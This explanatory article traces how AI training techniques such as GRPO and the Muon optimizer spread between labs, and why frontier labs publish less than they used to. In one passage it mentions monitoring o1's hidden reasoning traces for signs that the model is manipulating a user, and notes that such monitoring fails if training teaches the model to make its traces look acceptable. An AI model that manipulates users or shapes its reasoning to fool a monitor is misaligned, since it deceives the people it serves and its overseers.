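# How AI techniques pass from one lab to another

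## What passes between labs and what it takes to use it

AI techniques diffuse when methods invented in one lab come into use in others. A technique is a method for building, training or running AI systems that another lab could reuse, such as an architecture or a training recipe. A capability is something a finished model can do, such as solve competition mathematics problems. A channel is a route by which a technique or capability reaches a lab that did not invent it, such as a journal paper or a job change. Most of the interest is in frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day.

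A lab that receives a rival's techniques can get more out of the chips it already has. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organization RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. People disagree about whether the spread of techniques is good for the world, because it helps science and useful products but can also put dangerous capabilities within reach of more people. An inventor who wants to slow the spread for safety reasons first has to identify what they could withhold.

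A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and works by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when developers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Post-training is all the training after that, often at lower cost, and it turns the predictor into a model that follows instructions or works through problems. Customers mostly use the finished model through an API, an interface that sends their requests to the owner's servers and returns the output, while the weights stay on those servers.

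### News, idea, recipe, capability

Four things can pass between labs: only the news that something works, the idea of the technique, the full recipe with its settings, and the finished capability. Reinforcement learning on reasoning traces shows how much these differ. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.

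On September 12, 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced a model named o1. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI disclosed that it had applied large-scale reinforcement learning to the model's reasoning, and that scores kept rising with more training and more time spent reasoning. It did not disclose the algorithm, data or settings, so outsiders had to guess. The following week CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought OpenAI had used step-by-step examples produced by people.

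Bostrom (2011) argues in *Information Hazards*, a catalogue of the ways true information can do harm, that merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed at it. After o1, for example, other labs knew that the approach was worth a year of work. Bostrom adds that a clumsy attempt at concealment can show a rival which ideas are valuable.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm public since 2024, can be outlined in one paragraph. The model writes a group of attempts, each with its reasoning, at a question whose answer a program can check. An attempt scores +1 if its final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Each attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then adjusts the model's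 weights to make the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable, with a limit on how far one update can push them. The method needs no worked solutions from people.

Knowing this turned out not to be enough. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, ran plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), and scored 30 points on the AIME. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had reached 47 from the same starting model. The team, from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, then added one adjustment after another:

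| Cumulative change to plain GRPO | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Ignore attempts that hit the length limit, where the default is to punish them | 36 |
| Raise the upper limit on each update from 0.2 to 0.28 | 38 |
| Penalize length gradually over the last 4,096 of 20,480 tokens | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight, where GRPO gives every attempt equal weight | 42 |
| Skip questions that the model gets all right or all wrong | 50 |

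Adding the adjustments in a different order would probably have divided the 20 points differently. But all 20 came from adjusting a method that anyone could already read about, and some of the adjustments are tiny. One changed the limit on how much a token's probability can grow in a single update. At the usual setting of 0.2, the probability can grow by a factor of 1.2. That doesn't limit a token at 0.9 at all, while a token at 0.01 can only get to 0.012, so unusual lines of reasoning disappear and the attempts start to look alike. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 and leaving the lower one alone kept the attempts varied. Fourteen months later, *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) used the same values, 0.20 and 0.28, and credited *DAPO* for them. Its team could get from a paper what Yu and colleagues had to find by experiment.

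Other groups had also fallen short of DeepSeek's results, and by May 2025 there had been enough attempts to reproduce them for a survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Yu and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1 had left out important details. That seems plausible given the table, though DeepSeek may have reached 47 with quite different adjustments.

A capability can spread without the technique behind it. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI opened a preview of o1 to ChatGPT users and trusted API customers, who could use its reasoning without knowing how to produce it. OpenAI kept the raw reasoning traces hidden and gave competitive advantage as one reason, since a rival can train its own model on such text (distillation). Someone who obtains the weights has more than a customer does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that such a person can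 run and modify the model without doing any research, and that weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind them. But weights give the receiver only one model, which becomes outdated, while a technique can be used in every model the receiver trains afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made language models follow instructions well. A lab that had obtained it before publication would have had no immediate product, but its lead would have grown with each generation of models.

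### Why a short idea is hard to guard

RAND calls a technique an "algorithmic insight", meaning a new method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude weights, raw datasets and common knowledge from the term. They describe an insight by six properties.

An insight's size is the amount of information in it, which can range from a two-sentence prompting trick to a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. Access is the number of people inside the lab who need it for their work. Medium is where it is stored, usually in several places at once, such as source code, documents, slides, weights or somebody's head. Observability is how much an outsider can infer from the product. Outsiders could easily see the concept of a reasoning model once o1 was on sale, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no trace. Transferability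 is whether the insight works on other models and hardware, and shelf life is how long it will be before something better replaces it or somebody else finds it. Both affect what the insight is worth to a rival.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's value and its size, a view based on the judgement of the 20 experts they consulted, not on a count of leaks. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. In some cases, they say, a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen is enough. A compact idea is valuable because other people can apply it to other models without much adaptation, but one person can also memorise it and take it out of the building. To profit from the idea, the lab must also tell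 the engineers who will use it, and any of them could leak it.

Weights are easier to keep secret than techniques. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. A lab can keep a file that size on a few secured servers, and nobody can pass it on in conversation as they could a technique.

### Tacit knowledge

However, an old finding is that much of a method never gets written down. People acquire this know-how, called tacit knowledge, by doing the work. The sociologist Harry Collins studied it in *The TEA Set* (1974), which traced how the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, spread from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it to seven laboratories in Britain. The laser was inexpensive (£500 to £2,000), and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

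Most of the British scientists learned from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970 that the laser worked. A more detailed journal article followed in June. Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, including internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits and phone calls to a place that had a working laser, or through somebody spending a long period at another laboratory, as happened in 4 of the 12 links he mapped. He also heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the particulars but had never built the laser, and both failed.

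In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave an example of what the written sources missed. The laser has a big, heavy capacitor, and a builder with only a circuit diagram naturally stands it on the bench. The lead to the top electrode is then too long, so its inductance is too high and the laser does not fire. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that raises the capacitor close to the electrode.

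The inventors could not have written such things down, because they did not know which ones mattered. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One recipient found them impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape from templates and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of those lasers worked.

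It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI. Collins himself said the laser probably suited his argument unusually well, because the field was new and the skill was visible in hardware. Scientists also withheld some information deliberately. A member of the inventing laboratory told him that an article proves you have done it but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The shortfall in the first *DAPO* run could likewise come from know-how that DeepSeek never thought to write down, or from details that it chose to withhold. With software, unlike lasers, a complete release includes the settings that a paper omits, so the receiver has far fewer chances to get an unstated detail wrong. Still, *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that a local reproduction of another group's models scored a little below the published results, and does not explain why.

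### Compute, data and engineers

A lab with the recipe and the know-how still needs the resources to use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a stolen recipe is useful only to an actor with enough computing power, data and engineering talent, though an actor who lacks these can sell it to one who has them.

The resources needed depend on the technique. Reinforcement learning on a small model is within reach of a university group with good connections. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reports under 24 hours per run on 64 Ascend 910B chips for models with about 7 billion weights, or at most about 1,500 chip-hours. Preparing the data also takes work. Yu and colleagues gathered 17,000 mathematics problems and had a language model rewrite questions with awkward answers so that the answer became a whole number, which a program can check reliably. They skipped pretraining, the most expensive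 stage, by starting from a model that another company, Alibaba, had pretrained and given away.

Training a frontier model from scratch requires expensive hardware. DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts' estimates of well over $500 million for the company's hardware. A lab that borrows a training recipe can skip many of the trial runs, but it still needs the chips.

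### The channels

The table below classifies the channels by what they carry and whether the inventor has to do anything for them to work. It also includes independent rediscovery, in which a second lab finds the same technique on its own. Rediscovery is not strictly a channel, but it limits what an inventor can gain by closing the others.

| Channel | What it carries | Must the inventor act for it to open? |
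|---|---|---|
| Papers and preprints | The idea, and as much of the recipe as the paper includes | Yes, by publishing |
| Open code and shared training frameworks | The recipe in a form that runs | Yes for the inventor's own code; no for other people's reimplementations |
| Open-weight models | The finished capability, and some of the techniques behind it | Yes, by releasing the weights |
| Researchers who change employers | Ideas, recipes and tacit knowledge | No |
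| Conversation, shared suppliers, leaks and theft | Anything from bare news to full recipes, and in the case of theft the weights | No |
| Inference from a released product | The news that something works, and clues to the idea | Only by releasing or demonstrating the product |
| Distillation | Part of the finished capability | Only by letting outsiders see the model's outputs; permission is not necessary |
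| Independent rediscovery | Nothing passes, though news of a success can prompt the search | No |

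## Papers and preprints

A published technique usually goes through six stages before a rival gains anything from it. Researchers get a result, their employer clears it for release, and they post a paper. Rivals read it, and one of them tries the technique on a small model. If the test goes well, that lab risks using it in a large training run. The original lab controls only the first three stages and can't take the paper back once it is online.

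### From result to training run

Most AI papers now appear first as preprints, manuscripts that researchers put online without waiting for peer review. This checking by independent experts takes months and sometimes much longer. Schneider and Abraham (2025) mention in a footnote to *AI Exchange Platforms*, a study of the sites where people share models, that a journal editor kept their manuscript for 11 months despite several reminders. They withdrew it and then decided they had to redo their search for platforms.

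Conferences are slow even when nothing goes wrong. NeurIPS, one of the largest, usually takes submissions in May and meets in December, so a preprint posted at submission gives competitors about seven months to read it and try the technique before the talk. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, took only five months to go from its first paper on an optimizer called Muon to a report on Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model trained with Muon. Kimi K2 was already on a public leaderboard 11 days before the report's date.

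Preprints do not remove or speed up internal clearance, which a company can delay or refuse, as frontier labs now often do. They also do not shorten testing. Labs test a technique on small models first, because a large run costs millions of dollars, and then on progressively larger ones, because a technique can work well at one size and badly at the next.

### GRPO

DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, in a paper about a mathematics model called DeepSeekMath. The algorithm simplifies an older one, proximal policy optimization, which trains a second network (the critic) alongside the model to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO replaces the critic's estimate with the average score of a group of answers to the same problem, so the lab does not have to train or store a second network.

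In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had trained with GRPO. Much of the outside work on GRPO followed R1, although the paper describing the algorithm had been public for 11 months. R1 showed other labs that GRPO could produce a strong reasoning model, which the earlier paper could not have shown because it covered a small mathematics model. The outside work probably also grew because o1 had already shown what reasoning models could do and because DeepSeek released R1's weights publicly.

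*DAPO*, as described above, had to add settings and a set of checkable problems. DeepSeek has also kept adding to the method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on its next generation of models, describes a separate expert model for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions. Each expert first learns from high-quality examples in its domain. DeepSeek then trains it with GRPO, using reward models (models that score answers) built for that domain's criteria. Finally, DeepSeek trains a single model to imitate all the experts. A rival can copy GRPO from the paper in an afternoon, but it has to build its own examples, reward models and experts.

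### Muon

An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's weights after each batch of training text. For years nearly every lab used AdamW, which sets the step for each weight from that weight's recent history. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) published a rule that sets the step for a whole matrix of weights at once. They had noticed that a few directions dominate the usual update to a matrix, and guessed that the neglected directions also matter for learning.

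Muon evens them out. Any matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of each direction, called its singular value. Muon takes the running average of recent gradients as M and replaces it with something close to UVᵀ, in which every strength is 1. Computing this exactly would be too slow. Muon first scales the matrix down so that no strength is above 1, and then applies this polynomial to every strength s five times:

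f(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A direction with a strength of 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one pass and 0.99 after two. With later passes it varies between roughly 0.7 and 1.3, which is accurate enough in practice. The procedure needs only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do quickly.

Keller Jordan posted the definition of the Muon optimizer on X on October 4, 2024. His evidence came from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Switching from AdamW to Muon made training 35% faster and set a record on October 15, and the next 12 records, by seven different researchers, all used Muon. This is better evidence than most papers offer, because anyone who could get the same results with a well-tuned AdamW could have claimed a record. But the largest model in Jordan's tests had 1.5 billion weights. In a write-up later that year, he said he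 did not know whether Muon would work for models with more than 20 billion weights trained on more than a trillion tokens, or whether a large cluster could share the computation.

Moonshot took up both questions in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, February 2025), which reported that Muon's advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more text. Some weights grew so large that they might exceed the range in which the chips' number format is precise. Moonshot fixed this by adding weight decay, a standard part of AdamW that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Others working on Muon added it at about the same time.

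The size of Muon's updates also depended on the shape of the matrix. The typical change to a single weight is 1/√n, where n is the matrix's longer side. This is about 0.031 when n = 1,024 and 0.008 when n = 16,384, so large matrices learned too slowly and small ones too fast. Liu and colleagues multiplied each update by 0.2√n, which cancels the effect of shape and makes the changes about as large as AdamW's. A lab could then keep the learning rate it had already tuned for AdamW, which made switching much easier.

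Muon is harder to spread over many chips than AdamW because it needs the whole matrix to compute an update, while AdamW lets each chip update its own slice independently. Moonshot's version of Muon gathers the slices, computes the update and discards the parts that a chip does not need. This requires up to 25% more communication than AdamW. In tests on models of 0.4 to 1.5 billion weights, Muon needed about 52% as much computation as AdamW for the same result. Moonshot used it to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, on 5.7 trillion tokens, and released the code.

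*Dion* (2025), a paper from that April proposing another optimizer, estimated that Moonshot's implementation would add 24 seconds to each of a million steps, or about 278 days in total, on a training run like that of Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3. Jordan's write-up had put the overhead at 0.5%, but on the assumption that no chip repeats another's work.

*Kimi K2*, Moonshot's report of July 28, 2025, describes training a model with 1.04 trillion weights on 15.5 trillion tokens. This does not refute the estimate in *Dion*, because Kimi K2 consists of many small expert networks, whose matrices are far smaller than Llama's. Moonshot ran into a different problem in a trial with 53 billion weights, where some attention scores (the numbers that determine how much one token draws on another) rose above 1,000, a level that often makes training unstable. One known remedy was incompatible with the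 model's form of attention, and another acted too late in the calculation.

Less than ten months after Jordan's post, Moonshot had a fix, called QK-Clip. It checks the highest score in each attention head after every update and, if that score is above 100, shrinks the two sets of weights that produce it. A score of 400 is four times the limit, so in the simplest case the method halves each set, which brings their product back to 100. Only a few heads needed this, and the scores settled down on their own after about 30% of the run. The training loss, which measures prediction error, showed no sudden jumps.

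Other labs also adopted Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, from the Chinese lab Zhipu, among the models trained with it. DeepSeek used it for its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion weights, and cited both Jordan's write-up and Moonshot's first paper. DeepSeek devised its own way of dividing the work among chips and left out QK-Clip. *MeqMuon* (2026) notes that DeepSeek set the scaling factor to 0.18, where Moonshot had used 0.2 for both of its models. DeepSeek thus got both the idea and a constant found by experiment from a rival, and only had to adjust the constant slightly.

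Labs that adopt Muon for other architectures still have to find out which layers to use it on. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested it on two models of NVIDIA's Nemotron type, which combine attention with another mechanism, Mamba. Muon matched or beat AdamW overall, but one kind of Mamba layer trained better with AdamW.

### What papers leave out

Moonshot published its optimizer line by line, including the threshold of 100, but described its training data much more vaguely. The report names four domains (web text, code, mathematics and general knowledge), explains how Moonshot rewrote some of the material, and refers to an earlier report for most of the processing. A rival could reproduce the optimizer exactly but could not assemble the same 15.5 trillion tokens.

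Academic conference papers have become more complete. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) examined all 56,800 papers that five leading AI conferences published between 2014 and 2024. A language model read the text of each paper and answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the paper links to its code, uses public data or specifies the hardware. The team had refined the prompts on 400 papers that people had already annotated, and it checked 160 of the results by hand. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, but only 1.7% of the experimental papers from 2024 received a yes on all seven questions.

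Coakley and colleagues use these shares to estimate that the proportion of papers others could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. They applied two success rates from an earlier study to every year, 86% for papers with open code and data and 33% for papers with open data alone, and did not rerun any experiments. The estimate for 2024 is 0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33%, or 64%. Papers with private data add nothing to the total.

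The main weakness is the small size of the earlier study. The 86% is 6 papers out of 7, and the 33% is 5 out of 15. With only seven papers, the true rate behind the 86% could plausibly be from about 49% to 97%. The calculation also assumes that a paper with code was as easy to reproduce in 2014 as in 2024, and it counts a link to partial or vanished code as open code. Coakley and colleagues call the estimate highly uncertain. The direction is credible because papers share far more than they did, but the 64% deserves little weight.

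Two older studies tested papers directly. One team reimplemented the algorithms from 255 papers from scratch and reproduced 63.4% of the papers. Another team tried to run the code released with 601 computer science papers and succeeded for 48.3%, but did not check whether the results matched those in the papers.

Even a perfect reproduction may not show a frontier lab whether a technique works on larger models. In these studies, a result is reproducible if an independent team can draw the same conclusions from the same experiment, usually at the original scale. Jordan's results were reproducible from the first week, but Moonshot still found that the advantage faded on larger models. Conference papers are also a poor sample of what the big companies know. Coakley and colleagues found that papers with an industry author have documented their work at least as well as academic ones since 2018,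 but their share has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. They suspect that what companies still publish is mostly academic in character and no longer gives them a competitive edge.

### Which techniques hold at scale

The same five conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. Even a lab that reads them all can afford to test only a small fraction of their techniques in large runs, and most published techniques are never tested at that scale. Jordan complained that the literature was full of optimizers that nobody had adopted, despite claims that they beat AdamW. He reasoned that companies spending billions on training would have used them if they worked, and blamed researchers for comparing their own optimizers with a badly tuned AdamW.

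Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, retested eleven optimizers, tuning each with equal care. Muon was 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion weights. This is hard to reconcile with the result from Moonshot, where Liu and colleagues also tuned AdamW thoroughly but found Muon nearly twice as fast on models of similar size. *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025) supports Moonshot's result, reporting that Muon needed 48 to 52% of the computation AdamW did. Batch size, the amount of text used for each update, may explain part of the gap, since Muon gained from larger batches in the tests on Nemotron models and AdamW did not.

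The Muon optimizer gives every direction of an update equal strength. In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) argue that random or even inverted strengths work just as well. If they are right, labs adopted Muon without a correct explanation of why it helps.

A reader in a rival lab who had only these papers would find it hard to decide whether to use Muon. Extrapolating the trend that Wen and colleagues found would suggest no benefit in a frontier model. The decisions of Moonshot and DeepSeek are better evidence, because both companies used Muon in very expensive training runs that succeeded. Those runs show that Muon is safe to use at that scale, but not how much it saves, since neither company trained a second full-size model with AdamW for comparison.

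A lab can help its rivals without publishing anything new, by naming the public techniques in its latest model. This shows them which few of many thousands have worked in a large training run, and saves them the cost of finding out. A lab that adopts a public technique without saying so withholds this information, even though its rivals can all read the original paper. Outsiders can't count these unreported adoptions, so the dated histories of GRPO and Muon come from companies that chose to report what they used. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, now supports Muon in its own training software and cites Kimi K2 and GLM-5 as models trained with it.

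## Why frontier labs stopped publishing their methods in detail

In 2020 OpenAI published the number of layers in its best language model, the learning rate and the share of the training text that came from Wikipedia. In 2023 it would not even disclose the size of its latest model. Other frontier labs have become more guarded too, but the change is easiest to follow at OpenAI because it wrote up each major model when it announced it.

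### From GPT-2 to o1

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. OpenAI found the pages by following links from Reddit with at least 3 karma (the site's measure of approval). It published a technical paper with the post but held back the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations.

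OpenAI then released GPT-2's weights in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI releasing versions with 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Over those nine months, OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, mostly with little technical understanding, but no direct misuse. It admitted that it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

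*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on GPT-3, gave far more detail. It reported that the model had 96 layers and was trained on 300 billion tokens, in batches of 3.2 million, at a learning rate of 0.00006. It also listed five sources of text, with the size and weighting of each. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60% of the mix. There were so many of these pages that training covered less than half of them, while it went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. Brown and colleagues also admitted that a bug in their filter had left some test material in the training data, and that retraining would have cost too much.

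A competitor who knows how many weights a model has and how many tokens it was trained on can estimate how much computation a copy would need. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training a model with 175 billion weights on 300 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10²³ operations.

OpenAI stopped giving such figures with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the model is a transformer trained on public and licensed data and then on human feedback. It withholds details of the architecture, including the model's size, as well as the hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method.

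Most of what it did publish was test results, but one part dealt with method. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used thousands of times less computation, by fitting this curve:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The prediction was accurate, so competitors learned that a lab can forecast the result of a very expensive run before paying for most of it. But OpenAI scaled the chart so that GPT-4's compute equals 1, which let readers see the shape of the curve but not how much compute GPT-4 had used.

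People still tried to guess. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), from the same month, includes an estimate of GPT-4's size based on the chart. The estimate assumes that loss on computer code is comparable with loss on ordinary language, so it deserves little weight.

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it did not disclose the model's size or architecture. The accompanying safety document described the training data only as a mix of public data, data from partners and datasets made in-house. Customers saw a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw traces, although the announcement included the reasoning on several difficult problems as examples.

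| What OpenAI disclosed | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | o1 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | Withheld | Not given |
| Architecture | A larger version of the first GPT | Layers, widths and attention pattern | "Transformer-style" | Not given |
| Training data | 8 million web pages, chosen through Reddit | Five sources, with sizes and shares | Public and licensed data | Public data, data from partners and in-house datasets |
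| Training method | Next-word prediction | Next-token prediction, with batch size and learning rate | Next-token prediction, then human feedback; no settings | Reinforcement learning on reasoning; no algorithm or settings |
| Hardware and compute | Not given | NVIDIA V100 chips; compute shown in a chart | Withheld | Not given |
| Finished weights | Released over nine months | Kept | Kept | Kept |
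| Safety findings | Misuse research with four partner organizations | Section on misuse, bias and energy use | System card | System card |

A system card describes a model's risks and the tests its developer ran for them. Safety is the only row in the table where OpenAI's disclosures did not shrink.

### DeepMind's publication rules

Google published the transformer in 2017, and its AI lab DeepMind had a long tradition of open research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had become much stricter about publishing. According to Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), DeepMind held certain papers back for six months and required several approvals before publication. Three former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to release work that might help competitors or expose weaknesses in Gemini,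 Google's main model. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers from publication. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

All of this comes from one newspaper, which cited seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). But DeepMind defended the changes as a way to balance research with its competitive interests, so the account is probably broadly right.

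Six months is a long time in this field. Muon went from Jordan's first post to a trillion-parameter model at Moonshot in under ten months. A six-month embargo would have lengthened that by more than half, unless someone else had found the optimizer in the meantime.

PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* summarizes a Financial Times report from July 2026 that Google had overhauled DeepMind's research strategy. Over the previous year, Google had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

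### Competition or safety?

OpenAI gave only a safety reason for withholding GPT-2, and its actions mostly fit that reason. It published the method, which a company worried about competitors would have hidden. It held back the trained model, which a spammer would want. It was not selling GPT-2, and it released the weights publicly after nine months without visible misuse.

OpenAI cited both the "competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of large models when it withheld the details of how it built GPT-4. Outsiders will find it hard to separate the two motives, because a recipe that would help a careless developer would also help a competitor. OpenAI also promised to share further technical details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of publishing. A company with real safety concerns might do this, though the promise alone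 is weak evidence of them.

What OpenAI kept publishing fits the safety reason less well. It advertised its successes, while a lab that mainly wanted to avoid speeding up other developers would have kept quiet about them. The o1 announcement included charts showing that scores kept rising with more reinforcement learning, which came close to telling other labs what to try. Hiding things from competitors can't have been OpenAI's only commercial aim either. It presumably thought that impressing customers, investors and recruits was worth letting competitors see the results.

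OpenAI's safety argument for hiding o1's reasoning was that it wanted to monitor the traces for signs that, for example, the model was manipulating a user. Monitoring works only if training has not taught the model to make its traces look acceptable, and OpenAI did not want to show customers traces without that training. This is a reasonable argument for hiding them from the public, but OpenAI also cited competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training on the traces. OpenAI's announcement included a few example traces, which supports his reading, since a handful is useless as training data but millions would be very valuable.

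Another test of the safety explanation is whether labs that publish less about their methods still publish promptly about safety. OpenAI's 2018 charter predicted that the lab would do less traditional publishing and share more safety research. OpenAI released system cards for GPT-4 and o1, but by 2025 the record was worse. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google had released its new model without the usual safety documentation, and that OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks late. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers complained in August about the delay to Google's safety report. Such reports contain little that a competitor could use, so a lab that withheld its methods for safety reasons would have no reason to delay them.

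Competition therefore looks like the main motive since 2023, with safety secondary. Secrecy could still be good for safety, whatever the labs' reasons. The forum post *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight* praises DeepMind and others for apparently keeping research private, arguing that publishing it feeds an arms race.

### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, tries to measure disclosure across the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each recording whether a company adequately discloses a specific piece of information. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its use and effects after release. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index. The researchers compiled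 reports for the other six from public information, with AI agents helping to search and people checking every item.

The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use the models and what effects they have.

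The fall from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates the change. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the team made several of them stricter. The method of gathering information also changed. In 2024 every company submitted a report, and many reports contained information the company had not published before. In 2025 Mistral did not submit one, and its score fell by 37 points, more than any other company's. Wan and colleagues found that companies that write their own reports score considerably higher.

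OpenAI did send a report in 2025 but still lost 14 points, while Meta lost 29 and Google 6. Some companies have also clearly withdrawn information they used to give. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations to train its model, along with the energy and emissions. In 2025 it was still among the top scorers but disclosed none of the three, which revised criteria can't explain.

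Competition and safety only partly explain why labs keep their training data secret. Copyright is probably another reason, since a company that lists the books it trained on helps anyone who wants to sue. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

### The labs that still publish

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta averaged only 30 on the index, although the models the team scored were all open-weight. A company can publish every algorithm it uses and still score poorly, because 29 of the 34 indicators on building a model concern data and compute. The low scores are therefore compatible with the histories of GRPO and Muon, in which DeepSeek and Moonshot published their algorithms in enough detail for others to use.

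The low scores show that even these companies withhold some details. Moonshot was one of the most open labs of 2025, but its report on Kimi K2 described the optimizer precisely and the training text only vaguely. OpenAI disclosed more about its data in 2020, when it gave the sizes and shares of five separate sources, even though it was starting to publish less.

The best account of why a lab would publish at all is a few years old and deals mostly with Western companies. Cottier (2022), in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, studied GPT-3 and eight similar models and found that their developers had almost always published the architecture and training settings, even at leading companies with commercial reasons not to. His best guess was that researchers want others to be able to check their work because this brings them prestige, so labs that publish can hire good researchers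 more easily. Some developers also published in protest. When Meta released OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, it complained that restricted access made it hard for researchers to study how large models work.

Some of this probably also applies to the Chinese labs, which have to convince foreign researchers and customers that their results are real. They also lose less by publishing. Once a lab has released a model's weights, anyone can read the architecture from the files, so a paper describing it reveals little more. A lab that is behind the leaders can also assume that they already have something as good as most of what it publishes. But nobody can reconstruct the training data from the weights, and these labs describe it more vaguely than anything else.

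What a company sells also affects how much it publishes. Cottier cites NVIDIA, which released the code for training its Megatron model but not the weights. The code encouraged people to train models on NVIDIA's chips, and some of them wouldn't have needed to if they'd had the weights. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers on the index, all sell mainly to other businesses.

### A forecast from 2022

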